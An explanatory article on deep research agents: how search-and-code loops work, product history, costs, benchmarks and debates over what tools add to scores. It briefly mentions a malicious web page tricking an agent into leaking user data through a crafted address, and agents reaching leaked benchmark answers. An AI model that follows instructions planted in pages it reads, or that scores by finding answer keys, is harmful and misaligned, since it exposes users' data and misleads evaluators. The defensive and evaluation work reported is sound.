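# Deep research agents and what search and code execution add to AI models

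## What deep research agents are and how they work

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads the pages it finds, runs calculations and writes a report with citations, often working for many minutes on a single request. Google released the first product with that name in December 2024. OpenAI followed in February 2025, and by the end of April Perplexity, xAI and Anthropic had their own versions. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared the first three products with that name and concluded that they all do effectively the same thing: take a task, collect material from many websites and turn it into a report.

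The agents' test results also interested people who didn't need research reports. On hard question sets, the agents scored far above models that answered without tools. Some observers took this as a sign that existing models already have considerable ability that cheap additions, such as a search engine, can bring out. Whether they were right depends on how the agents work, what the companies changed besides adding tools, and what questions the tests contain.

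A research agent is any language model that repeatedly searches, reads, runs code and chooses its next step until it can answer or write a report. Several companies gave the product name "deep research" to research agents that return a long report with citations. When capitalized, "Deep Research" refers to one company's product.

### From recall to tool calls

A language model on its own produces text one fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from everything before it. Its knowledge of the world comes from training and is stored as a very large set of numbers, so it has no documents to look up. This works well for common facts. If asked about an event after its training data ends, or a figure that appeared on two obscure pages, the model will usually still answer just as fluently, but the answer may be wrong. It can also work through a long division in text but get a digit wrong.

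Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text before answering. This makes the models better at planning and arithmetic, but it does not give them new facts. For example, a model cannot use reasoning alone to work out how many people enrolled in a clinical trial if that figure was not in its training data.

A tool call is a request that the model writes in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The model has no internet connection of its own. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from there. The scaffold also manages what the model keeps in memory and limits the time and number of steps.

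An agent calls tools repeatedly, unlike a chatbot with a search box, which makes a single call. The model's own output determines whether there is another round. Willison quotes Anthropic's engineers, who define agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

### One question from start to finish

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document for its product, includes a sample question that needs both a browser and a calculator: "What percentage of Gold medals in the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden?" OpenAI gives no log of a run, so the example below reconstructs one from the parts the company describes, using illustrative medal counts.

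The product may begin by asking the user a clarifying question. *Agents Go Deep*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions this as a regular first step. In this example, the one question it might ask is whether a winning relay team counts as one medal or four. Medal tables count one per event, and most users would mean that.

The model then writes a plan as intermediate text. It needs two numbers, Sweden's gold medals and the total number of gold medals, and one medal table probably has both. Users do not see this text in full. According to OpenAI, a second model, a version of o3-mini with its own instructions, summarizes the reasoning.

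The model then writes a search call, perhaps "2012 Summer Olympics medal table". The scaffold runs the search and returns a list of results, and the model clicks on one. OpenAI blocked the system from building arbitrary web addresses, because a malicious page could otherwise trick the model into putting a user's private data in one. The agent therefore reaches pages only through search results and links.

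Suppose the first page is a newspaper's table from August 2012. The model scrolls to Sweden and finds that it won one gold medal. But the table lists only each country's medals, with no total. It may also be out of date, because Olympic officials stripped some athletes of their medals years later, after retesting old samples for doping. The original plan didn't cover either problem, so the model revises it, searches for a table that has been kept up to date, opens it and finds 1 gold medal for Sweden and 302 for all countries together.

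This step distinguishes an agent from a fixed sequence of search and summary. OpenAI describes it as backtracking and reacting to information as it comes in.

The model writes a line of Python, 100 * 1 / 302, and the scaffold returns 0.3311. The Python environment has no internet access for security reasons, so it cannot fetch the table and the model has to copy the two numbers into the code. If the model copied a number incorrectly, the answer would be wrong even though Python did the arithmetic correctly.

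Finally, the model writes its answer, about 0.33 percent, and links to the table. The table contains the two counts but not the percentage, which may not appear on any web page, so a reader who wants to check it has to redo the division. The run ends because the model wrote an answer instead of another tool call.

A real research task follows the same process but takes longer, with perhaps hundreds of pages to read, several abandoned plans and a report of many sections. Systems differ in how many of the steps the model chooses and how many a programmer has fixed beforehand. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) examines an open system, Open Deep Research, that barely had a loop. It turned the user's question into a single query, opened the top result and told the model to answer from that page alone, without trying again if the page was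 the wrong one.

The rebuilt version, which adds the missing parts, shows how a scaffold works. A first prompt has the model list the specific constraints in the question, such as names, dates and places. A second has it turn these into sub-questions, which go into a queue. The scaffold runs the same search several times for each sub-question, because the ranking of results changed between attempts, and keeps the pages that appear most often. The model extracts only the passages relevant to the sub-question. It then fills in a form with a proposed answer, a confidence rating, the constraints met so far and any new sub-questions. The scaffold uses the form to decide whether to run another round or stop, and it also stops when it reaches its limit on time or rounds.

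In that system, programmers set the order of the work and the model filled in the steps. OpenAI instead trained its model on browsing tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that were graded well. The model learned to plan and backtrack through that training. Two products can therefore offer the same tools but differ greatly in how well their models use them.

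### The products from 2021 to 2026

Language models were searching the web before anyone sold deep research as a product. Allabadi and colleagues trace the idea to WebGPT, a 2021 system that sent queries to Bing and cited what it found, but only for single questions. *Agents Go Deep* points to gpt-researcher, an open project whose agents were searching the web in 2023.

Google released Deep Research, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to paying subscribers on 11 December 2024. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024), the company's announcement, describes a process close to the loop above, but the agent first shows its research plan, which the user can revise or approve. The agent then spends a few minutes searching, reading and starting new searches based on what it has learned. It produces a report with links, which the user can export to Google Docs.

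OpenAI launched its deep research product on 2 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes the model behind it as a version of o3, a reasoning model the company had not yet released, optimised for browsing and data analysis. The launch therefore introduced a new model, a set of tools and the model's training in using them at the same time, which complicates any before-and-after comparison.

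Other companies soon released similar systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, set out to reproduce OpenAI's system, without the training, in 24 hours. Its version is also called Open Deep Research, but it is a different project from the one that Allabadi and colleagues rebuilt. Perplexity, a search company, released its own Deep Research on 14 February. Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025) reported that anyone could use it for free up to five times a day, while OpenAI limited its product to Pro subscribers. According to the United Nations University's chronology, xAI released its model Grok 3 three days after Perplexity's release. Grok 3 included a mode called DeepSearch. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes it as an agent that searches the web and compiles detailed reports.

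Anthropic launched a feature called Research on 15 April. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) described it as a series of searches that build on one another, across the web and the user's email, calendar and documents. In a later engineering post, Anthropic says that one model, Claude Opus 4, leads while copies of a smaller one, Claude Sonnet 4, search as its subagents. Each subagent has its own working memory, reads its share of the pages and passes back a condensed version. Anthropic gives the example of a request for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This job splits easily into parallel pieces, and a single agent searching one company after another failed to finish it.

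The separate product then began to merge into the general assistant. On 2 May 2025 Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had added a light version of Research to Claude's ordinary web search, which now adjusted its depth to the question. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which gave the research agent a visual browser so that it could work with pages as they appear on screen as well as with their text. The older deep research stayed in the menu, and an update on 10 February 2026 let users connect it to other applications, limit its searches to trusted sites, and interrupt a run to redirect it. Perplexity went further. By June 2026, according to the blog The Daily Pac (2026), its Deep Research had become a mode inside a larger product called Computer, which sends parts of a question to more than 20 models from different companies.

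In late 2026, the leading general models search and run code in a loop by default, and "deep research" on a menu mostly means a longer run and a longer report. Researchers no longer need a special product to study such agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tests agents under common conditions, plugged general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 into two scaffolds, one of them Hugging Face's. In early 2025, testers measured what tools contribute by adding them to a model, but now that the leading models have tools by default, testers have to remove them to make the same comparison.

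### Running time and cost

At launch, OpenAI said deep research took 5 to 30 minutes to run. An ordinary chat reply takes seconds. For much of the extra time, the model is generating or reading text, which uses computation that the company pays for on every request. Computation used while answering is called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used once to train the model.

OpenAI called deep research "very compute intensive" and limited Pro subscribers to 100 queries a month, while everyone else had to wait for access. The German technology site heise online concluded in *OpenAI presents deep research* that OpenAI's costs were likely to be high. It also noted that users have to check the report afterwards, which takes time not included in the advertised minutes.

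Deep research became cheaper partly because a smaller model took over some of the queries. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a lightweight version that ran on o4-mini and raised the monthly limits to 250 queries for Pro, 25 for the cheaper plans and 5 for free users. Once users reached their limit for the full version, their queries went automatically to the lightweight one. The same button could therefore start two different models in the same month, which makes it hard to say how good "deep research" was in 2025.

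Anthropic's agents use about 4 times as many tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure text) as a chat does, and its systems with several agents use about 15 times as many, according to Anthropic figures reported by Constellation Research. Anthropic's engineers wrote that using several agents helps mainly because it lets the system use enough tokens on the problem.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports the actual cost of running each model on 165 questions from GAIA, a test described below that asks for answers a few words long. In the project's own scaffold, o4-mini on a low reasoning setting cost $73, or about 44 cents a question. Claude Opus 4 in Hugging Face's scaffold cost $1,686, a little over $10 a question. The scaffold accounts for a good part of that, since Claude Opus 4 cost $666 in the project's own scaffold, even on a high reasoning setting.

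A company can also choose how much to spend on running an agent. A chart on OpenAI's launch page shows that its agent's pass rate on internal expert tasks rises with the maximum number of tool calls allowed. A research agent's score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget.

### Three tests

Three sets of questions often come up in arguments about these agents. They are hard for different reasons, and a search engine helps with each in a different way.

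Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert knowledge organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe 2,500 of them in over a hundred subjects, with a large share in mathematics. (OpenAI's launch page refers to more than 3,000 questions, so its first results come from an earlier edition.) About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. For example, hummingbirds have a small oval bone on each side, embedded in the tissue where a tail muscle attaches, and one question is how many paired tendons this bone supports. Another is which syllables in a Hebrew psalm verse are closed, according to recent scholarship on medieval pronunciation.

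A model can attempt the whole exam without the web, and the paper's own evaluation simply prompts models for their reasoning and a final answer. The organisers required questions to be "non-searchable", meaning that a simple lookup should not give the answer away. But an agent that reads ten papers on bird anatomy is doing more than a simple lookup, and it may well find the answer about the tendons. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the question went forward only if the models failed, or did worse than chance on multiple choice. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low early scores were therefore partly by design.

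GAIA tests practical competence. The questions are tedious for a person but not deep. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, a group mostly from Meta and Hugging Face, wrote 466 of them, each with one short answer that software can check by near-exact match. They kept back the answers to 300 for a public leaderboard. People took about 6 minutes for the simplest questions and 17 for the most complex. The test has three levels:

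- Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and no more than five steps. One asks how many patients enrolled in a 2018 trial on acne and a stomach bacterium, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health.
- Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. An example comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content lies from the federal standard.
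- Level 3 questions can take any number of steps. One starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts, asks the solver to work out which astronaut group the smaller-looking one belonged to, and then wants the member of that group who spent the least time in space, with the minutes.

A model without web access can answer only some GAIA questions. Some come with a file that contains everything needed, such as a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales, and the model can answer them with a code interpreter. Others can be answered from memory. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reprints a Level 1 question that asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to reach the Moon at his record pace. A model that has memorised his record and the distance can calculate the answer, and small errors in those figures are lost in the rounding.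 Most of the remaining questions require a particular page or document, and without it the model can only guess.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests search in isolation. People wrote its 1,266 questions by starting from an answer, such as a television series, and picking several facts about it that together fit nothing else. Allabadi and colleagues quote one that asks for a short-lived series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father worked in law enforcement for more than three decades. Finding the title might require going through the casts of hundreds of forgotten shows, but anyone given the title can confirm it in a few minutes by looking up the cast.

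InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* reports that the question writers made sure the problems were hard by checking the first page of results for five Google searches and aiming for problems that would take most people more than ten minutes. They also confirmed that GPT-4o with and without browsing, the reasoning model o1 and an early version of OpenAI's own research agent all failed. OpenAI also ran several models on BrowseComp without web access. A model tested that way has to recall a series that fits, from facts that rarely appear together in one text. Of the three tests, BrowseComp comes closest to measuring search alone, but it least resembles what users ask for, since people seldom want one obscure name from a report.

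Results on all three usually come as pass@1, the share of questions an agent answers correctly on a single attempt. The number of attempts matters more for agents than for plain models. As *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* points out for GAIA, the live web returns different results at different times and the agent chains many steps together, so it can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Developers can exploit this variation by reporting pass@N, which *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on another GAIA agent, defines as the probability that at least one of N independent attempts is correct. That figure can only rise with N. OpenAI used pass@12 for some of the hacking exercises in its system card, while for GAIA it published both pass@1 and a consensus of 64 attempts. A company could offer its customers a consensus answer,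 at 64 times the cost. It couldn't offer them a pass@12 result, because picking out the successful attempt requires an answer key, which someone ordering a report doesn't have.

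## Three explanations of why the agents scored higher

When OpenAI launched deep research, it reported that the agent scored 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.1 percent for its reasoning model o1 and 13.0 percent for o3-mini, which took only the questions without images. The result drew attention at once. *We're in Deep Research*, a round-up of early reactions, quotes a post by the journalist Kevin Roose, who had written about the exam ten days earlier, when the best model scored 8.3 percent.

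Part of the jump comes from the way the organisers screened questions against the leading models of the time. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that models released afterwards "look better than they deserve" as a result. That would be true even of a new model with no tools.

The launch also combined a new model, tools and training, and OpenAI's table has no row for the same model without tools, so nobody outside the company could tell from the table how much each change contributed.

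Some people thought the agents scored higher because the tools brought out ability the models already had. The agent's developers gave much of the credit to stronger reasoning and to training. Sceptics thought the tools had mostly supplied answers, and that the reports contained too many errors to count as expert work.

### Tools bring out ability that models already have

This idea predates the products. The World Economic Forum's *ChatGPT’s web search and the path to AI agents* (2023) raised the possibility that models about as capable as GPT-4, with more sophisticated software around them, could reach "human-comparable performance on diverse tasks". Developers can build tools faster than they can train frontier models, and many more people can build them. *On agentic generalist models*, an online essay, goes further and claims that giving even fairly old models a full set of tools and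 agents would look like five years of progress overnight.

The best-known version comes from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length forecast of AI progress that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) asks readers to imagine having to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail, including people who could solve it on paper. Language models had to work that way until researchers began prompting them to reason step by step, and their maths scores then rose sharply. In his view, the models already had the ability but "were hobbled in an obvious way".

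He calls removing such restrictions "unhobbling". It covers improvements that do not require a better base model (the model after the first and most expensive stage of training) and that often cost a fraction of what that stage costs. Tools are one example, and he compares a model without them to a person forbidden to use a calculator or computer. His other examples are step-by-step reasoning, scaffolds, longer inputs, training on human feedback and further training after the base model is complete.

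Aschenbrenner had figures to support this. On a benchmark of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent, while an agent called Devin solved 14 to 23 percent. On tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5 percent, the released version 20 percent, and later versions with better training, tools and scaffolds nearly 40 percent. The METR figures are good evidence that the same base model can produce very different scores, but weaker evidence about tools, because the later versions also had better training.

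He concluded that "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there". He listed things models could not yet do, such as spending a day or a week researching a problem and then writing a long report. Eight months later OpenAI was selling a product that did something similar in under half an hour, which made his account look far-sighted.

He also expected large gains from letting models work for longer. He estimated that models in 2024 could coherently use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. He called the difference a "test-time compute overhang", meaning that models could do much more if someone found a way for them to use the extra time.

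The low exam scores of early 2025 fit this view well, because testers had given the models nothing to consult. Few people would judge a doctor or a historian on what they could recall without books or the internet. If a browser and a code interpreter are enough to double or triple a score, the earlier score partly reflected the lack of tools, and anyone who took it as a measure of the model's ability underestimated it.

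OpenAI used similar language at launch, saying that deep research "unlocks significant new capabilities". It also called the product a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across nearly all intellectual work, because it considered synthesising knowledge a prerequisite for creating it. That may be true, but a system that can synthesise knowledge could still lack other prerequisites. OpenAI also attributed the agent's record scores to its training, so the launch text only partly supports the idea that tools released ability already in the model.

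Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the largest claim about Deep Research's value. Every's *Does OpenAI’s Deep Research Put Me Out of a Job?* (2025) quotes his "very approximate vibe" that it could handle "a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks" worldwide. Every calculated that 5 percent would mean 8.2 million American workers, assuming each task is a whole job. But Altman was talking only about tasks, and most jobs involve many tasks that a written report can't replace. He also gave no measurement to support his estimate.

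*The End of Search, The Beginning of Research*, from Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, made a more modest case based on the same product. Mollick had watched OpenAI's other new agent, Operator, fail repeatedly at a task in its browser. He still thought companies could already build economically valuable agents for narrow jobs using "current LLM technology", and deep research was his example.

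Others linked the exam score directly to AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Dan Hendrycks, one of the exam's organisers, thinks models will have matched humans in this respect once they score above 50 percent. The magazine added that AGI would then presumably be approaching. That inference needs an argument, since giving short exam answers is a small part of what an expert does.

The term "hobbling" was still in use in 2026. Envisioning's glossary entry *Hobbling* (2026) credits it to Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, although Aschenbrenner had written about hobbled models two years earlier. Cherny uses the term for product design that keeps a model from showing capabilities it already has.

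### From higher scores to shorter timelines

In AI circles, a timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI or something close to it will arrive. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The full argument from the agents' scores to an earlier date has several steps:

1. On hard questions, models with search and code score far higher than models without them.
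2. The tools caused most of the difference.
3. The tools worked by letting the models use ability they already had.
4. Existing models are therefore more capable than their scores without tools suggest.
5. Other cheap additions, such as long-term memory and full use of a computer, will bring further gains of similar size.
6. Higher scores mean that the systems can do more useful work, including research on AI itself.
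7. Current forecasts leave these gains out.
8. Highly capable AI will therefore arrive sooner than those forecasts indicate.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. People who credit reasoning and training for the higher scores deny premise 2, that the tools caused most of the difference. People who think the tools supplied answers deny premise 3, that the models already had the ability. They also deny premise 6, that higher scores mean more useful work, because they found errors in the reports.

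Premises 5 and 7 could fail even if the tools work as well as their admirers claim. The gain from first connecting a model to the web comes only once, and even a large one does not guarantee that memory or computer use will bring another. Some forecasts also include such gains already. Aschenbrenner projected three trends: more computing power, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling", which includes giving models tools. A successful research agent was roughly what he expected, so it gave him little reason to bring his date forward, though it should have surprised someone who had extrapolated from computing power alone.

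People care about this omission because it could be large. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, some improvements made after training help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1 percent of the cost.

### Stronger reasoning and training produced the gain

Three weeks after the launch, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product at OpenAI, explained their approach in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Before returning to OpenAI, Tobin had worked at a startup that built agents the way most were then built. A programmer laid out a fixed graph of steps, and a language model chose the next step at some of the junctions. He said this was a fast way to build a prototype, but that it "falls down pretty quickly in the real world",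 because nobody can foresee every situation the agent will meet.

Tobin also said that the models in these systems often chose badly at the junctions because their developers had trained them on tasks that only resembled those choices. Since "you get what you optimize for", as Tobin put it, OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning on whole browsing tasks and rewarded the outcome the user wanted.

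Fulford argued that research requires flexibility because an agent may find something on a live page that makes its plan useless. She doubted that anyone could write a script as flexible as the strategies a model learns through training. She and Tobin thought scripts were suitable for predictable work, and Tobin preferred human-written rules for hard limits, such as never touching a particular database.

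The interviewers asked how much of the magic was live access to the web and how much was the chain of thought, a question they took from a post by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. "I think it's definitely a combination," Fulford said. She said other search products were less flexible and less creative because they lacked the end-to-end training. She also attributed much of the agent's skill in analysis to o3 itself.

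In that answer, she gave the tools some of the credit but did not quantify it. Fulford and Tobin had seen internal comparisons that outsiders had not. They also had a commercial reason to emphasise training, since a competitor can copy a search tool much more easily than a trained model.

Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI, was more definite. In a post reproduced in *We're in Deep Research*, he wrote that the important breakthrough was a model "trained to take actions as part of its CoT [chain of thought]". Earlier agents strayed from long tasks and stopped making progress, a problem he considered "now fixed". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the product "an extremely simple agent", just o3 with a browser and the ability to run Python. If the software around the model is that simple, it probably isn't the source of the gain. But his description could also support crediting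 the tools, because it implies that a browser and Python were all o3 needed to become useful.

The history of search products is the best independent support for this explanation. Willison wrote in 2025 that search-based research with AI "actually works now". He had wanted it for two and a half years and saw the first glimpses in early 2023, in Perplexity and the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing. Those products already gave a language model access to the web. If access were enough to bring out a model's ability, Bing should have done research competently in February 2023, but Willison describes its launch as a spectacular failure.

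This comparison is confounded too, because both the models and the scaffolds had improved by 2025. An early chatbot that runs one search and summarises the results is a poor test of what the same model could do when allowed to run dozens of searches in a loop and change its plan as it went.

Comparing Google's product with OpenAI's has a similar problem. The round-up says that Google's agent collects its sources first and then writes, while OpenAI's goes back to search whenever it needs to. It calls this "a huge upgrade". But Google's announcement describes an agent that starts new searches based on what it has learned. The two products also ran on different models, so the better reports could have come from the model, the training or the design of the loop.

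Training and unhobbling also overlap. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats post-training mainly as a way of drawing out what the base model already contains. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. On that interpretation, OpenAI's reinforcement learning also drew out existing ability. Aschenbrenner counts post-training as a form of unhobbling, so he could agree with nearly everything Fulford and Tobin said.

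They would still disagree with someone who thinks a search engine alone is enough. A programmer can connect an existing model to a search engine in an afternoon, but OpenAI had to collect hard browsing tasks and train one of its strongest models on them, in a project that Fulford said began about a year before the launch. Adding search to an old model would produce little of the gain that depends on such work. That gain comes more slowly, and mostly to companies that can afford the work.

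### Tools supply answers, and the reports contain too many errors

In the same interview, Fulford told a story about her brother's friend's father, who was sure that ChatGPT had given him a wrong answer about an Austrian general. He found a record in a public library that proved it. Deep research later got the answer right. Fulford offered this as a success, and for a user it was. But ChatGPT may simply have lacked the record, and a correct answer that depends on finding one document is little evidence of how well a model thinks.

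A high exam score doesn't show whether an agent reasoned its way to the answers or found a page where someone else had already worked them out. The agent may even have found the test's answer key. OpenAI blocked several websites during its GAIA test because the answers had leaked widely online.

The subjects in which the agent improved give mixed evidence on whether search explains its higher score. Hendrycks guessed that deep research would help most in fields such as medicine, classics and law, where much of the difficulty is finding the right text. OpenAI said the largest gains over o1 were in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics. Search could explain a good part of the gain in the humanities, but in mathematics o3's stronger reasoning or the Python tool seems more likely to have helped.

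Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has a broader reason to doubt that the ability was in the model. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit procedures such as computer programs. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes language models as efficient at recognising patterns where perfect results aren't required, but as "an inefficient way to reason a plan", and recommends "different tools for different jobs". On this view, when a model passes a calculation to Python, the gain comes from combining the two. Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues that the success of such combinations supports the approach he has long defended. When someone on X asked why he saw the laboratories' use of such tools as a failure, Marcus replied that he didn't.

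Marcus was much less welcoming towards the reports. In *Deep Research, Deep Bullshit, and the potential (model) collapse of science*, he warned of a product that "can write science-sounding articles on demand". He worried that text can read like research and still be wrong, and that enough of it would damage both science and later AI models.

In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans tested the complaint on a subject he knew well, using a sample report on smartphones from OpenAI's product page. The report put the iPhone's share of the Japanese market at 69 percent, citing Statista and Statcounter. Statcounter had not shown that figure for more than a year. Statista's number, which came from the research firm Kantar, was nearly the reverse: 63 percent for Android and 36 percent for iPhones. A survey by a Japanese regulator put Android at about 53 percent.

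Evans thought both sources were poor choices for this question, and that the agent had then failed to copy their numbers correctly. If he has to check every figure in a table, the table saves him no time. He doesn't think gradual improvements in the models solve this, because a table that is 91 percent right is no more useful to him than one that is 85 percent right. "I can't trust it," he wrote. He considered a system that was always right a different kind of product, and did not know whether one was possible.

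He concedes that an expert who needs a 20-page report could get a draft in a couple of hours instead of a couple of days and then fix the mistakes. This weakens part of his objection, because the number of mistakes matters to that expert: three errors take less time to fix than thirty. His objection is strongest for readers who can't recognise the errors, who are also the most likely to need the report.

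Ben Thompson, an analyst who was much more enthusiastic than Evans, wrote in Stratechery's *Deep Research and Knowledge Value* that o3 pointed towards AI systems that can be "given tasks and trusted to complete them". The agents could clearly be given tasks, but Evans's complaint is about whether they can be trusted to complete them.

Specialists who tried the product in their own fields disagreed. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist with early access, asked about two cancer cases, one of them within his expertise, and called both reports "simply impeccable". An antitrust lawyer quoted in Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* said, "I would use this model professionally." The economist Kevin Bryan had the agent draft a paper on an American tariff of 1890 and said he had received worse papers to referee. But when he asked for a theory paper, the result was nowhere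 near having even one new finding.

Other testers in the same round-up of reactions were less impressed. One tested the agent on a complex subfield he knew well and judged about 90 percent of the report a coherent summary and 10 percent "total nonsense". A non-expert could not have told the two apart. Hendrycks asked the agent for comments on a draft paper and found that it repeatedly attributed to him claims he hadn't made.

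Steve Sokolowski gave the agent his own complaint from a lawsuit and told it to argue for the other side. Its weak arguments came from websites that lawyers write to attract clients. When it worked from the text of actual cases, it did much better, and one argument was exceptional. His test suggests that some errors begin with the choice of sources, which better instructions or training might improve. OpenAI had listed this weakness at launch, along with invented facts and trouble conveying uncertainty.

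These were individual impressions of a few reports, and the testers used different standards. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* acknowledged that the tool "still makes mistakes" but praised its speed and the average quality of its analysis. This is compatible with Evans's view, because good average quality does not make any particular number safe to use. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI’s new ‘deep research’ agent is still just a fallible tool* (2025) held the agent to the standard of a human expert, and its full title adds that it is "not a human-level expert".

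A similar disagreement appeared in 2026 over ordinary use of chatbots. OpenAI had begun to attribute low use to a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans, in a passage quoted on Willison's blog, called this a way to avoid admitting that the company lacked "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that many people regularly need.

### Where the explanations disagree

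Five questions separate the three explanations:

- How much does a model's score rise when testers give it tools and change nothing else?
- How much of that rise comes from finding the answers online, whether in a leaked answer key or on a page where someone has already solved the problem?
- How much do models gain from training in the use of tools, beyond what they gain from access to the tools alone?
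- How often are the facts and citations in the finished reports correct, and can readers spot the ones that aren't?
- If the gains are real, do they give forecasters a reason to expect faster AI progress, or had the forecasts already allowed for them?

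## The same model with and without tools

OpenAI's launch table compared deep research, which scored 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, with models that had neither a browser nor Python. The press treated the difference as progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam* reported that the top accuracy on the exam had improved by 183 percent in two weeks. That figure matches a rise from 9.4 to 26.6 percent, and 9.4 percent is the table's score for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the figure came from those scores, it compares models from two different companies, one with tools and one without, and DeepSeek-R1 was tested only on the questions without images.

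Deep research and o1 come from the same company, but the models differ. Measuring what the browser and Python contributed therefore requires running the same model with and without them.

### Splitting the launch score

In April 2025, ten weeks after the launch, OpenAI released o3, the model whose early version it had used for deep research. OpenAI (2025), in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, describes a model that can use every tool in ChatGPT. Its reported scores on the exam were 20.32 percent without tools and 24.90 percent with browsing and Python. Both fall between o1 and deep research, so they divide the 17.5-point rise into steps:

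- From o1 (9.1 percent) to o3 without tools (20.32): 11.2 points.
- From o3 without tools to o3 with browsing and Python (24.90): 4.6 points.
- From o3 with tools to deep research (26.6): 1.7 points.

Nearly two-thirds of the rise appears before the model has any tools. The tools add about a quarter, and the remaining tenth covers any other differences between deep research and the released o3, such as deep research's extra training in browsing.

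The tools' share of the rise depends somewhat on the starting point. Measured from o3-mini, which scored 13.0 percent, the whole rise is 13.6 points. A better model accounts for 7.3 of those points and the tools still account for 4.6, which raises the tools' share to about a third. This calculation is less reliable, however, because o3-mini, like DeepSeek-R1, was tested only on the questions without images.

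The early o3 may also have been weaker than the model OpenAI released in April. OpenAI could measure its score without tools. If that score were 15 percent, for example, tools and browsing training together would account for 11.6 of the 17.5 points, or about two-thirds.

The questions changed too, because OpenAI tested deep research on an earlier and larger edition of the exam. If the organisers removed questions that were easy to look up, the released o3 had less to gain from a browser than deep research did. OpenAI also checked the April runs more strictly. A second model read every attempt and marked it wrong if the agent had opened a page whose main purpose was to give the exact answer. The remaining 1.7-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the systems, especially since a gap of about two points can arise by chance on a test of this size.

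A less obvious problem is that the sum depends on the order of the steps. o3 replaces o1 before tools are added, so the 4.6 points are the gain from giving tools to o3. Tools might have helped o1 less, since it was worse at planning and had no comparable training in using a browser. In that case, some of the gain requires both tools and a good enough model, and can't be credited to either alone.

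Even with these reservations, it is hard to attribute most of the launch result to the browser and Python. The jump from 9.1 to 26.6 percent probably came partly from a much stronger reasoning model that the public had not yet seen.

### Tool gain and recovered share

The tool gain is a model's score with tools minus its score without them, on the same questions. For o3 it is 24.90 − 20.32 = 4.6 points.

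Points are awkward to compare between models, because a model that already answers most questions has fewer left to win. It helps to ask what share of the questions a model missed on its own it can answer once it has tools:

recovered share = (score with tools − score without tools) / (100 − score without tools)

Tools raised o3's score by 4.58 percentage points, which is 5.7 percent of the 79.68 points it missed without them. If the exam has 2,500 questions, o3 missed about 1,990 without tools and about 115 fewer with them.

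Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, on the exam by Phan and colleagues. It scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them. The tool gain is 7.9 points, and the recovered share is 7.9 / 43.2, or 18.3 percent, which is about 200 of the 1,080 questions it had missed. Its tool gain is less than twice o3's, but its recovered share is more than three times o3's.

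Both measures show only the net change, because they subtract the questions a model loses from the ones it gains. A model with a browser can lose a question by abandoning a correct answer after reading a bad page. The recovered share is also calculated as if a perfect score were possible. If some answers in the key are wrong, fewer questions are left to recover than the formula counts, and this error matters more for a model that already scores near the top.

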